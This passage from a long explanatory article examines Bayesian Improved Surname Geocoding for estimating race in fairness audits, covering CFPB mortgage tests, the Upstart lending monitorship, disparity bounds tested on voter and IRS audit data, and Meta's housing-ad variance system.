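where the sum runs over all races r′. The US census supplies P(r | s) for 151,671 surnames, which cover about 90% of the population. It does not supply P(g | r, s), the share of people with a given race and surname who live in the area. BISG therefore assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live:

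P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

P(g | r) is the share of people of race r nationwide who live in the area, not the share of the area's residents who are of race r. The CFPB's example is a person named Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Smiths in this group | Group's US adults who live in California | Product | BISG probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
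| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. State of residence is weak evidence of a person's race, so the CFPB normally uses the census block group, a much smaller area. If Smith lives in a block group with 600 Black, 300 white and 100 Hispanic adults, the same calculation gives a 77% probability that Smith is Black. This is higher than the 22% from the surname alone or the 60% from the neighbourhood alone, because Black people make up a larger share of both Smiths and the block group's residents than of the country as a whole.

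The independence assumption can fail. In the CFPB's example, the estimates would be less accurate if Black people with the surname Jones were especially likely to live in a certain neighbourhood.

### Accuracy by group

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which it knew the applicants' race. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a random member of the group is given a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member, so guessing would score 50%.

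| Group | Reported share | BISG estimate | Correlation with reported race | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.77 | 94% |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.70 | 95% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 0.81 | 94% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.83 | 97% |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.05 | 68% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06 | 68% |

BISG is nearly useless for the last two groups. It ranks people well for the other four, but its probabilities are inaccurate. It overestimated the number of Black applicants by 20%, and only 44% of applicants given a 50–60% probability of being Black had reported being Black. The CFPB says this is probably because the census describes the whole population, while mortgage applicants are disproportionately white. Black people made up 12% of US adults in 2010 but 6% of mortgage applicants. Applicants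 for car loans or credit cards may differ from the population in other ways, but nobody can measure how without race labels.

The test also left out 12% of the original sample, nearly all because their surnames were not on the census list.

Elliott and colleagues had found similar correlations among members of a health plan. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several proxies on mortgage data and found that BISG predicted reported race best. But even the best proxy may not be good enough. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) started from about half of the US credit population, and its subtitle states that the available data "do not meet analytical requirements".

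### What a cut-off does

The CFPB used the probabilities directly, so the second Smith would count as 77% Black and 22% white. Other analysts give each person a single label if one probability exceeds a cut-off, often 80%. With an 80% cut-off, this Smith would not count as Black at all. The CFPB's counts show how an 80% cut-off would have affected its mortgage sample.

| Group | Members who get the right label | People with this label who do not belong |
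|---|---|---|
| White | 88% | 3% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 73% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 65% | 13% |
| Black | 39% | 11% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1 of 248 | 5 of 6 |
| Multiracial | 0 of 741 | 3 of 3 |

Most people labelled Black are Black, but the cut-off misses 61% of Black applicants. This matters if the missed applicants fare differently from the others. Chen and colleagues derived the resulting error in a group's approval rate, and their formula simplifies to

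error = w × (outsiders' rate − found members' rate) − m × (missed members' rate − found members' rate),

where w is the share of people with the label who do not belong to the group, and m is the share of members without the label. For Black applicants in the CFPB's sample, w is 0.11 and m is 0.61. If outsiders and missed members were both approved 10 points more often than found members, the cut-off would understate the Black approval rate by 5 points. For white applicants, with a w of 0.03 and an m of 0.12, the same differences would shift the rate by only about 1 point.

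The group members identified by a cut-off are unrepresentative of their group. Black applicants with a high estimated probability of being Black mostly live in heavily Black neighbourhoods, where incomes tend to be lower, so lenders approve them less often than Black applicants elsewhere. An example with two neighbourhoods separates this effect from differences between residents of the same neighbourhood. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A 50% cut-off labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as A and everyone in the low-income one as B. The first and third policies below come from Chen and colleagues.

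| Approval rates (high-income, low-income) | True gap in favour of A | Gap with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: 100%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points |
| Everyone: 75%, 25% | 20 points | 50 points |
| A: 70%, 20%; B: 80%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points |
| A: 80%, 30%; B: 70%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points |

Under the second policy, the lender treats neighbours alike and the cut-off overstates the gap by 30 points. If the lender favours B within each neighbourhood, the error rises to 36 points, and if it favours A, the error falls to 24. A cut-off can therefore also understate a gap, if a lender treats neighbours very differently but varies little from one neighbourhood to another.

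To see which effect dominates in practice, Chen and colleagues used about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with known race. The public data contain no surnames, so their proxy was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. Cut-offs of 50%, 80% and 90% all overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, because the estimated Black and Hispanic rates were too low while the white rate was about right. The error generally grew with the cut-off, and the share of applicants left without a label rose from 6.5% at the 50% cut-off to 63% at 90%. The paper shows the size of the errors only in charts.

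These results contradict the CFPB's expectation that a cut-off might make disparities look smaller. The lower error at a 50% cut-off is no reason to prefer it. Most people in the data lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. This lowered the estimate and partly offset the overstatement, but this offset could be larger or smaller for another lender. Using the probabilities as weights instead of a cut-off understated the gaps. For Asian applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, the cut-offs produced errors in both directions.

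### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Using race in a credit decision is disparate treatment, so a lender that finds a disparity cannot set a separate approval threshold for each race. But it can use estimated race during development to choose among models that do not take race as an input. The best-documented case is Upstart, an online lending platform whose machine-learning model uses credit records and other data, including education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers from colleges serving minorities paid more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, monitor its model.

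Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment. The company's software then turns the prediction into an interest rate and rejects applicants whose rate would exceed the lender's maximum. The monitor used BISG probabilities as weights. It did not test for disparities affecting American Indian or multiracial applicants because the estimates for them were too unreliable. Its main measure was a group's approval rate divided by the white approval rate. In the earlier loan example, the same ratio for group B relative to group A would be 36/57, or 0.63. A statistically significant ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives, and the ratio for Black applicants was below that threshold.

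Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search:

1. An optimisation program tries many combinations of the model's input variables and training settings.
2. The monitor measures each candidate's accuracy and its disparities for every group it can test.
3. It rejects candidates that are meaningfully less accurate, create a significant disparity for another group, worsen an existing one, or predict risk less accurately for some group.

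The monitor had to decide what counted as "meaningfully less accurate". Upstart tests its model by dividing past loans into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the one left out. With five parts, the average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential scale, so the monitor treated any candidate within 10 points of the existing model as equally accurate.

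| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which puts any model whose predictions differ at a disadvantage. The public report leaves out most of the approval ratios, so outsiders cannot tell how much fairness would have improved in exchange for the lost accuracy. Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, and the monitor recommended applying the method to later versions instead.

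Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the 10-point standard, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart's test looks at the difference between two models on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's are 5 points higher on each. Upstart's test would detect that the alternative is worse on every part. The monitor's test would miss this because the alternative's average error is well within the existing model's range of uncertainty.

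The monitor replied that a consistent loss can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the development period but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. This is weak evidence, because the later loans were also used to choose the alternative's variables. The monitor also warned that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model if it had to match the accuracy of a model optimised for that same measure.

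Upstart's test is the better way to find out whether accuracy falls, but it doesn't establish how large a fall is acceptable. The monitor's standard is a poor way to set that limit because it depends on the amount of testing. With 15 test results instead of five, the permitted loss would shrink from 10 points to about 5, even though the business hadn't changed. Some lenders avoid this problem by setting a limit in advance, such as a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure.

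### How proxy errors steer the search

Errors in BISG can prevent a search from starting. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 43% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86. If weighting by BISG probabilities puts the Black approval rate at 46%, the measured gap shrinks from 7 points to 4, the ratio rises to 0.92, and the lender does not investigate further.

The error varies with whom a candidate model approves, so during a search it can put the candidate models in the wrong order. A constant error would do little harm because it would leave the order unchanged. For example, two models might each approve ten more people in the two neighbourhoods above than the existing model does.

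| Who gets the ten extra approvals | True change in the gap | Change measured with probability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members of B and three of A in the low-income neighbourhood | 4 points narrower | 4 points narrower |
| Ten members of B in the high-income neighbourhood | 10 points narrower | 4 points wider |

The second model helps group B more, but the search would select the first, because each approval in the high-income neighbourhood counts as 70% A and 30% B, whoever receives it. The search therefore favours models that help people in areas where the group is concentrated, and can miss models that help members living elsewhere. A cut-off would make this worse by counting all ten approvals in the second row as group A.

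The search also cannot protect groups that BISG fails to identify. A candidate model that harmed American Indian applicants would pass all of the monitor's disparity checks. These problems arise from the proxy, not from Upstart's model, and the monitor's reports do not measure their size.

### The dispute over car loans

BISG became controversial through a case against Ally, a large car lender. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally of charging minority borrowers more. Ally denied discriminating but settled for $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers.

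Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane of the consultancy CRA published the main critique in 2014. They tested BISG on mortgage data and found that it inflated the disparity in interest for African-Americans by 87%, according to F&I and Showroom, a car-finance magazine. The magazine also reports that, with a cut-off of 80% probability, BISG identified African-Americans correctly less than 25% of the time. This probably means that fewer than a quarter of African-Americans scored above the cut-off, since 89% of the people above it in the CFPB's sample were Black. The car dealers' association, NADA, cites the study's finding that BISG overestimated the number of African-Americans by 41%, about twice the error in the CFPB's own test.

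NADA also argued that the CFPB ignored legitimate reasons for price differences, such as a dealer's discount to match a competing offer. *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race*, a 2016 Law360 article by consultants, pointed out that the CFPB did not know which borrowers were minorities, so it would probably offer compensation to many who were not.

The CFPB published its method and code in September 2014, two months before the CRA study. In that paper, the CFPB stressed that BISG was more accurate than surname or address alone, that the agency used the probabilities without a cut-off, and that statistical analysis was only one factor in its reviews. NADA complained that the CFPB had rejected the CRA study without giving reasons. The law firm Orrick (2014) noted that the CFPB's paper did not explain how the agency made sure it was comparing similar borrowers.

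Chen and colleagues found that cut-offs caused the overstatement of disparities in their study. The CFPB said it did not use cut-offs, so the finding weakens the charge that its disparities were inflated. It only weakens the charge, because the study covered approvals rather than interest rates and its proxy lacked surnames. The objection about compensation is stronger, because payments go to individual borrowers, and probabilities can give a reasonable estimate for a whole group while leaving the race of any one borrower uncertain.

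### The law in late 2026

In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules, as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports. The CFPB then proposed to change Regulation B in November 2025 and published a largely unchanged final rule on 22 April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, in effect since 21 July 2026:

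- Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying for credit is narrower.
- Special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups, face new prohibitions and conditions.

According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB argues that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and that these words do not refer to a policy's effects. The three changes remove the main federal reason for lenders outside the mortgage market to estimate race, but they do not let lenders ask about it, and disparate treatment remains illegal. The restrictions on special-purpose programmes apply to for-profit lenders (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026), so they affect the kind of programme that Upstart had itself proposed to reduce disparities.

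On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged all three changes in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the Legal Defense Fund, a party to the Upstart agreement, is among the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

Several states still enforce their own disparate-impact rules. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, maintain that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress and that federal and state protections against disparate impact remain enforceable. California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts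 fair-lending enforcement*).

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending and automated decisions. On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association claims the rule lets challengers rely on census figures instead of a lender's own applicants and does not require a gap to be large or statistically meaningful. It argues that the safest way to comply would be to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. A search like Upstart's partly answers this objection. The finished model never receives an applicant's race, but developers still use estimated race to choose the model.

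## Predicting voter turnout with estimated race and a few true labels

The monitor of Upstart's model had estimates of race but no true labels. Even a small labelled sample can show which way such estimates err. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024) assume that a developer has race probabilities for everyone and true labels for a few people, perhaps 1% of the data. The probabilities give two estimates of disparity, and the true labels help show whether the real disparity lies between them. In tests on voter records and COMPAS, classifiers trained with this method met their fairness targets far more often than those of rival methods, but the benefit for measuring disparity is less clear.

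### Two estimates from one set of probabilities

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 residents each. In one, 80% belong to a group, and a model gives 40% of residents a positive prediction. In the other, 20% belong to the group, and 60% of residents get a positive prediction. The developer knows only where people live, so each person's estimated probability of membership, b, is 0.8 or 0.2.

The probability-weighted estimate counts everyone partly as a member and partly as a non-member:

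Σ bŶ / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)Ŷ / Σ (1 − b).

The estimated rate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 for members and 0.56 for non-members, so the estimated disparity is −0.12.

The regression estimate is the slope of the straight line that best fits the predictions when plotted against the probabilities:

Σ (Ŷ − mean Ŷ)(b − mean b) / Σ (b − mean b)².

Here the rate falls by 0.2 as b rises by 0.6, so the slope is −0.33. Both estimators have been used in fair-lending work, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

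The weighted estimate is exact if race makes no difference within a neighbourhood. Members then have a lower overall rate only because most of them live where the rate is 40%. The regression estimate is exact if only race matters, so that members have a rate of 33% and non-members 67% wherever they live. The next table shows other cases that fit the same neighbourhood rates.

| Members' rate minus non-members' rate within each neighbourhood | True disparity | Position relative to the two estimates |
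|---|---|---|
| +10 points | −5.6 points | Closer to zero than both |
| 0 | −12 points | Equal to the weighted estimate |
| −10 points | −18.4 points | Between them |
| −33 points | −33 points | Equal to the regression estimate |
| −40 points | −37.6 points | Further from zero than both |

### When the truth lies between them

Whether the estimates bracket the true disparity depends on two gaps:

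- The race gap is the difference in rates between members and non-members who have the same estimated probability.
- The proxy gap is the change in the rate, among people of the same race, as the estimated probability rises.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that, in a large enough dataset, the true disparity D lies between the two estimates if both gaps are positive on average or both are negative. With A = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the estimates approach

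weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Ŷ, A | b)] / Var(A),

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Ŷ, b | A)] / Var(b).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. E is an average over people. The covariance in the upper formula captures the race gap, and the one in the lower formula captures the proxy gap. When both covariances are negative, as in the middle row of the table, the weighted estimate is too close to zero and the regression estimate is too far from it.

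In the bottom row the gaps have opposite signs, because members do worse than non-members within each neighbourhood, but people of the same race do slightly better in the neighbourhood with more members (among members, 32% against 28%). The true disparity therefore lies beyond both estimates. The top row shows the reverse case.

The theorem also covers equal opportunity and equalised odds, where the calculation uses only people with the relevant outcome.

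The weighted estimate always equals the regression estimate multiplied by Var(b) / (mean b × (1 − mean b)), which is 0.36 in this example. This factor depends only on the proxy and reaches 1 if the proxy identifies everyone's group with certainty. Because the factor is positive, the two estimates always have the same sign, so their matching signs are not evidence that the direction of the disparity is right.

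### Turnout in six southern states

Elzayn and colleagues tested the bounds using voter records for Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina from L2, a company that sells voter data. Voters in these states report their race, so the researchers could hide the labels and later compare the estimates with the truth. A logistic regression predicted who voted in the 2016 general election from sex, age and five measures of income, education and home value. The researchers estimated race probabilities with BISG, adding first names where possible.

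In each state, they measured the disparity between Black and other voters among 150,000 people, 1,500 of whom had true labels. The next table gives the demographic parity results for four states, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model predicted voting less often for Black people.

| State | True disparity | The two estimates | Interval with margins of error | Interval from the earlier method |
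|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | −16 | −27 and −12 | −40 to +1 | −56 to +29 |
| Georgia | −13 | −22 and −12 | −30 to −4 | −56 to +33 |
| Louisiana | −14 | −12 and −7 | −19 to 0 | −54 to +26 |
| South Carolina | −10 | −8 and −3 | −18 to +7 | −62 to +29 |

The earlier method, from Kallus and colleagues, gives bounds that include every disparity consistent with the data. Across six states and three measures (demographic parity, true positive rates and false positive rates), the new intervals were on average 3.8 times narrower than these bounds, and at most 5.5 times narrower. All 18 new intervals contained the true disparity.

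They did so partly because of the margins of error. In six of the 18 cases the true disparity was not between the two estimates, and in five of those it was further from zero than the regression estimate, which is supposed to be the upper limit on its size. Elzayn and colleagues write that their bounds almost always reveal the direction of the disparity. That is true of the estimates alone, but 14 of the 18 intervals contain zero once the margins are included.

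A simpler method, which the study does not include, would probably have done better here. If the 1,500 labelled people are a random sample, a developer can compare the predictions for Black and other voters in that sample directly. In Florida the sample would include about 210 Black voters, enough to measure the demographic parity disparity to within about 7 points either way. That interval is 14 points wide, compared with 41 in the table. The reported margins are puzzling, because a regression on 150,000 Florida voters should have a margin of about 1 point, not 13. But even with 1-point margins, the study's interval would be about 17 points wide.

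The bounds are more useful when the labelled people are not a random sample. A direct comparison then requires the disparity in the sample to match that in the population, while the bounds require only the signs of the two gaps to match.

### Capping the outer estimate

A developer who wants to keep the true disparity within 10 points can cap the regression estimate, the larger of the two, at 10 points. The positive rates in the two neighbourhoods could then differ by at most 6 points. If the gaps have the same sign, the true disparity is also at most 10 points.

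A cap alone is not enough, because a model can satisfy it and still be very unfair. Suppose 50% of people in each neighbourhood get a positive prediction, which makes both estimates zero. The model could still favour non-members within each neighbourhood:

| | Members with a positive prediction | Non-members with a positive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood with 80 members | 30 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
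| Neighbourhood with 20 members | 0 of 20 | 50 of 80 |
| Both | 30% | 70% |

The race gap is negative and the proxy gap is positive, so the theorem does not apply. Training has to exclude such models, which the true labels make possible. The algorithm computes the regression estimate on the whole training set and the two gaps on the labelled people. It penalises violations in each round.

The algorithm solves the problem twice, once requiring both gaps to be zero or positive and once requiring both to be zero or negative, and keeps the more accurate model. It needs both gaps because the proxy gap alone limits the disparity in only one direction, so a model could stay below a cap of +10 points with a true disparity of −40. Constraining the race gap as well prevents this because the true disparity must then have the same sign as the estimates.

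These requirements also exclude fair models that have a small disparity but gaps of opposite signs. Elzayn and colleagues describe the result as the best model whose fairness their measurement technique can guarantee. As with robust training, the proof does not cover the single model that the experiments use.

### Training on Florida voters

For the training test, Elzayn and colleagues used data on 150,000 people from Florida, where the unconstrained model had the largest disparities (14 to 16 points). They again had 1,500 true labels. Their 2023 preprint lists targets of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points for each of the three measures, for 12 experiments in total. A method met a target if its disparity on new data, averaged over ten trials, was no larger than the target.

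| Method | Florida targets met | COMPAS targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Capped regression estimate with gap conditions | 12 of 12 | 34 of 36 |
| Fair training on the labelled people alone | 0 of 12 | Only large targets |
| Robust training with soft assignments | 1 of 8 | Only targets above 10 points |
| Fairness constraint on the labelled people, accuracy on everyone | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

The robust method of Wang and colleagues could not run on demographic parity, because its code does not support that measure. It was also at a disadvantage on the other two measures, because Elzayn and colleagues chose its settings by checking fairness on the labelled part of a validation set, which works out at about 360 people. The last row is an extension that Mozannar and colleagues had only outlined, for cases where some people disclose their group. Elzayn and colleagues had to implement it themselves,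 so its poor result is not evidence against the two-stage method for randomised labels.

Training on the labelled people alone probably failed because 1,500 labels are too few to confirm that a disparity is small. If the disparity can be measured only to within about 7 points, a model can meet a 4-point target by chance and miss it on new data. The capped method uses the same 1,500 labels only to check the signs of the gaps, and it computes the regression estimate on the full training set.

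The perfect score is based on averages, and single runs were less reliable. According to the preprint's appendix, the gap conditions held on the labelled people in about 81% of runs, and the regression estimate met its cap in 75%. On new data, the range set by the two estimates and their margins contained the true disparity in about 97% of runs. In the preprint's tests, small neural networks missed their targets more often than logistic regression did.

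Accuracy was usually within 2 percentage points of a fair model trained with everyone's true label. A 2-point loss is noticeable on this task, since the unconstrained model is right 67% of the time and predicting that everybody votes would be right about 57% of the time. The gap was larger at the strictest targets (4 and 6 points for demographic parity and 4 points for true positive rates), mostly because the method reduced disparity further than the fully labelled model did. At the same target, the method lost up to 5 points less accuracy than rival methods. Training on the labelled people alone missed the targets but gave a better trade-off at moderate levels of demographic parity.

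### COMPAS and simulated data

The COMPAS test used 6,128 people, about 613 of whom had true race labels. A neural network trained on Florida voter rolls used names to estimate whether each person was Black. Without constraints, the disparity was 28 to 29 points for demographic parity and true positive rates, and 21 points for false positive rates.

The method met 34 of 36 targets, with accuracy that Elzayn and colleagues call comparable to the other methods'. But for five of the 12 true-positive-rate targets, at least one other method was more accurate at the same disparity. For demographic parity, the method adapted from Mozannar and colleagues had a similar trade-off between accuracy and disparity over much of the range, though it rarely reached the requested disparity. A developer who can adjust the tolerance after measuring the result on true labels may therefore gain less from the new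 method than one would expect from the table.

The intervals for measuring disparity on COMPAS were only 1.7 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues, and half of the 1,226 people in the test had true labels. With so many labels, there is even more reason to measure the disparity directly.

The researchers used a simulation to test how many labels a developer needs before training on them alone is enough. They varied the number of features from 10 to 50, the size of the dataset from 5,000 to 50,000 people and the labelled share from 0.5% to 40%. Training on the labelled people alone reached the target in only one setting, with 10 features and the largest dataset. With 50 features, even 10,000 labels were too few. But the researchers designed the simulated data to satisfy the gap conditions, which favours the new method.

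### Racial disparity in US tax audits

Researchers first used the bounds to measure racial disparity in audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which does not record race. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, Treasury economists worked with Stanford researchers after a 2021 executive order required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Their study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), covers 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

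The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a disparity of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the disparity was 1.34 points. If the gap conditions hold, Black taxpayers were therefore 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as everyone else to be audited. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not establish which group the IRS audited more often.

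To check the conditions, economists at the Treasury matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list race. Both gaps were positive. The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, and among taxpayers of the same race, audits became more common as that probability rose. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues had expected the first pattern because names and addresses do not fully capture racial differences in marriage, which affect audit risk. They had expected the second because distinctively Black names are associated with lower incomes, and over part of the income range audit rates fall as income rises.

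Most of the disparity arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Within this group, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points higher. Among people who did not claim the credit, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the upper bound did not hold for this group. The North Carolina data did not provide confirmation that both gaps had the same sign, and the true disparity in those data was slightly larger than the regression estimate.

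### Changing what the audit model looks for

The IRS selects most EITC claims for audit automatically and without using race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues looked for the cause of the racial disparity in what the selection model is designed to find. They used data from audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which reveal errors that ordinary audits would have missed. With these data they simulated other ways of selecting the same share of EITC claimants, 1.45%. Two of the simulated rules rank claimants by the errors an audit would find, which is impossible in practice but useful as a benchmark. The other two rank them by a model's predictions.

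| Selection rule | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

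A model designed to find wrongly claimed credits produces nearly the same disparity as the IRS, while one designed to find all underreported tax reverses the disparity and finds more money. The results differ because the models flag different errors. Claims for children who do not qualify lead to large credit errors and are more common among Black claimants (about 27% of returns against 16%), perhaps partly because of differences in marriage rates and the rules for unmarried parents. The largest sums of underreported tax come from hidden business income, mostly among claimants who are not Black.

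The change would make audits more expensive. Returns with substantial business income would make up 93% of audits instead of 3%, and each costs about $370 to check, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits in the short term.

Estimated race is used only to compare the rules, as in the search for a less discriminatory lending model. The simulated rates are less certain than the overall disparity, because the North Carolina check covers actual audits and each new rule would have its own race and proxy gaps. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues report similar results with the regression estimate, but that estimate is always a multiple of the weighted one, so it could not have shown a disparity in the opposite direction.

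### When the labelled sample misleads

The labelled people can satisfy the gap conditions while everyone else violates them. For example, a bank might get its labels from customers who answer a survey, most of whom have secure jobs. If the proxy gap has the opposite sign among the remaining customers, the bank's cap no longer limits the true disparity, and the bank could not detect this from the probabilities or the survey. The risk is greater in training than in measurement, because the algorithm adjusts the model until the labelled people meet the conditions. The bank could reduce the risk of overfitting by keeping some labels out of training, but this would not solve the problem because those labels would come from the same unrepresentative survey.

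The tax researchers faced this problem with their North Carolina voters, who were neither a national sample nor all of the state's taxpayers. They reweighted the matched taxpayers to resemble the US population and repeated the check with voter records from six other states, with similar results. Reweighting cannot correct for differences that the data do not record.

If the labels show that the gaps have opposite signs, the estimates still bound the true disparity, but only on one side. The true disparity must be above both estimates if the race gap is positive and the proxy gap is negative, and below both if the signs are reversed.

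The theorem also requires the probabilities to be accurate. For example, 80% of the people with an estimated probability of 0.8 should belong to the group. Suppose the neighbourhoods in the earlier example are 70% and 30% members, but the proxy still assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the outcome depends only on race, the true disparity is −50 points, far beyond the regression estimate of −33. For equal opportunity, the probabilities must be accurate among people with a positive outcome, which census data cannot ensure.

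A developer can correct the probabilities by fitting a line to the labelled sample that predicts true membership from estimated membership, then using its predictions instead. Elzayn and colleagues' proxy tended to overestimate the probability that a voter was Black, but they found that their method worked despite small errors of this kind. The correction again depends on the labelled people being representative. The method compares one group with everybody else, so a developer has to repeat it for each race, and Elzayn and colleagues leave combinations such as race and sex to future work.

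## Meta's system for balancing the audience of housing ads

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built estimated race into a running system, whereas Upstart's monitor and the tax researchers used it to study or compare models. Meta designed its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to adjust who sees a housing ad while the ad is running, so that the people who see it resemble the wider audience the advertiser chose. Meta met the targets it had agreed with the US Justice Department, but in an outside test, ads under the system reached fewer people and cost more per person.

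An advertiser on Meta's platforms chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that these algorithms relied in part on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, Meta had to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the act. It also stopped using one audience-selection tool for housing ads and developed the Variance Reduction System (VRS). In January 2023 the Justice Department announced numerical targets for the system and court oversight until 27 June 2026.

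### The variance measure

The VRS compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who saw the ad. Meta measures both in impressions, and an impression is one display of an ad to one person. Somebody who saw 60 ads in those 30 days therefore counts twice as much in the eligible audience as somebody who saw 30.

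An ad's variance (a different quantity from variance in statistics) is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares in the two audiences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but men receive 62% of the ad's impressions and women 38%, the variance is ½ × (12% + 12%), or 12%. For the ad's actual audience to match the eligible audience, 12% of the impressions would have to go to women instead of men. The same formula applies to Meta's four categories for race: white, Black, Hispanic and other.

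Zero variance amounts to demographic parity among eligible people, weighted by how many ads they see. Treatment can differ greatly even when the variance is small, especially for small groups. At a variance of 10%, men in the example would see the ad 1.5 times as often as women (60% against 40%). An ad that no Black person sees can also have a variance of only 10% if Black people make up 10% of the eligible audience.

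Meta weights people by past impressions because it cannot know who will log on while an ad is running. This carries earlier differences in ad delivery into the baseline. For example, if an audience has 500 men and 500 women, and each woman has seen 1.5 times as many ads as each man, the eligible shares are 40% men and 60% women. An ad delivered equally to men and women would then have a variance of 10%. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide from the advocacy group Upturn, argues that fairness goals should not depend on earlier delivery.

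### Adjusting bids without group labels

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes a cycle of measurement and adjustment:

1. Meta estimates the eligible shares from a sample of users. Sex comes from their profiles. For race, Meta uses BISG with ZIP codes and a 50% cut-off.
2. The ad runs without adjustment for its first *k* impressions. The system counts them by group, adds random noise to each count for differential privacy, and calculates the variance.
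3. Whenever the ad could next appear, a controller decides whether to change its bid.
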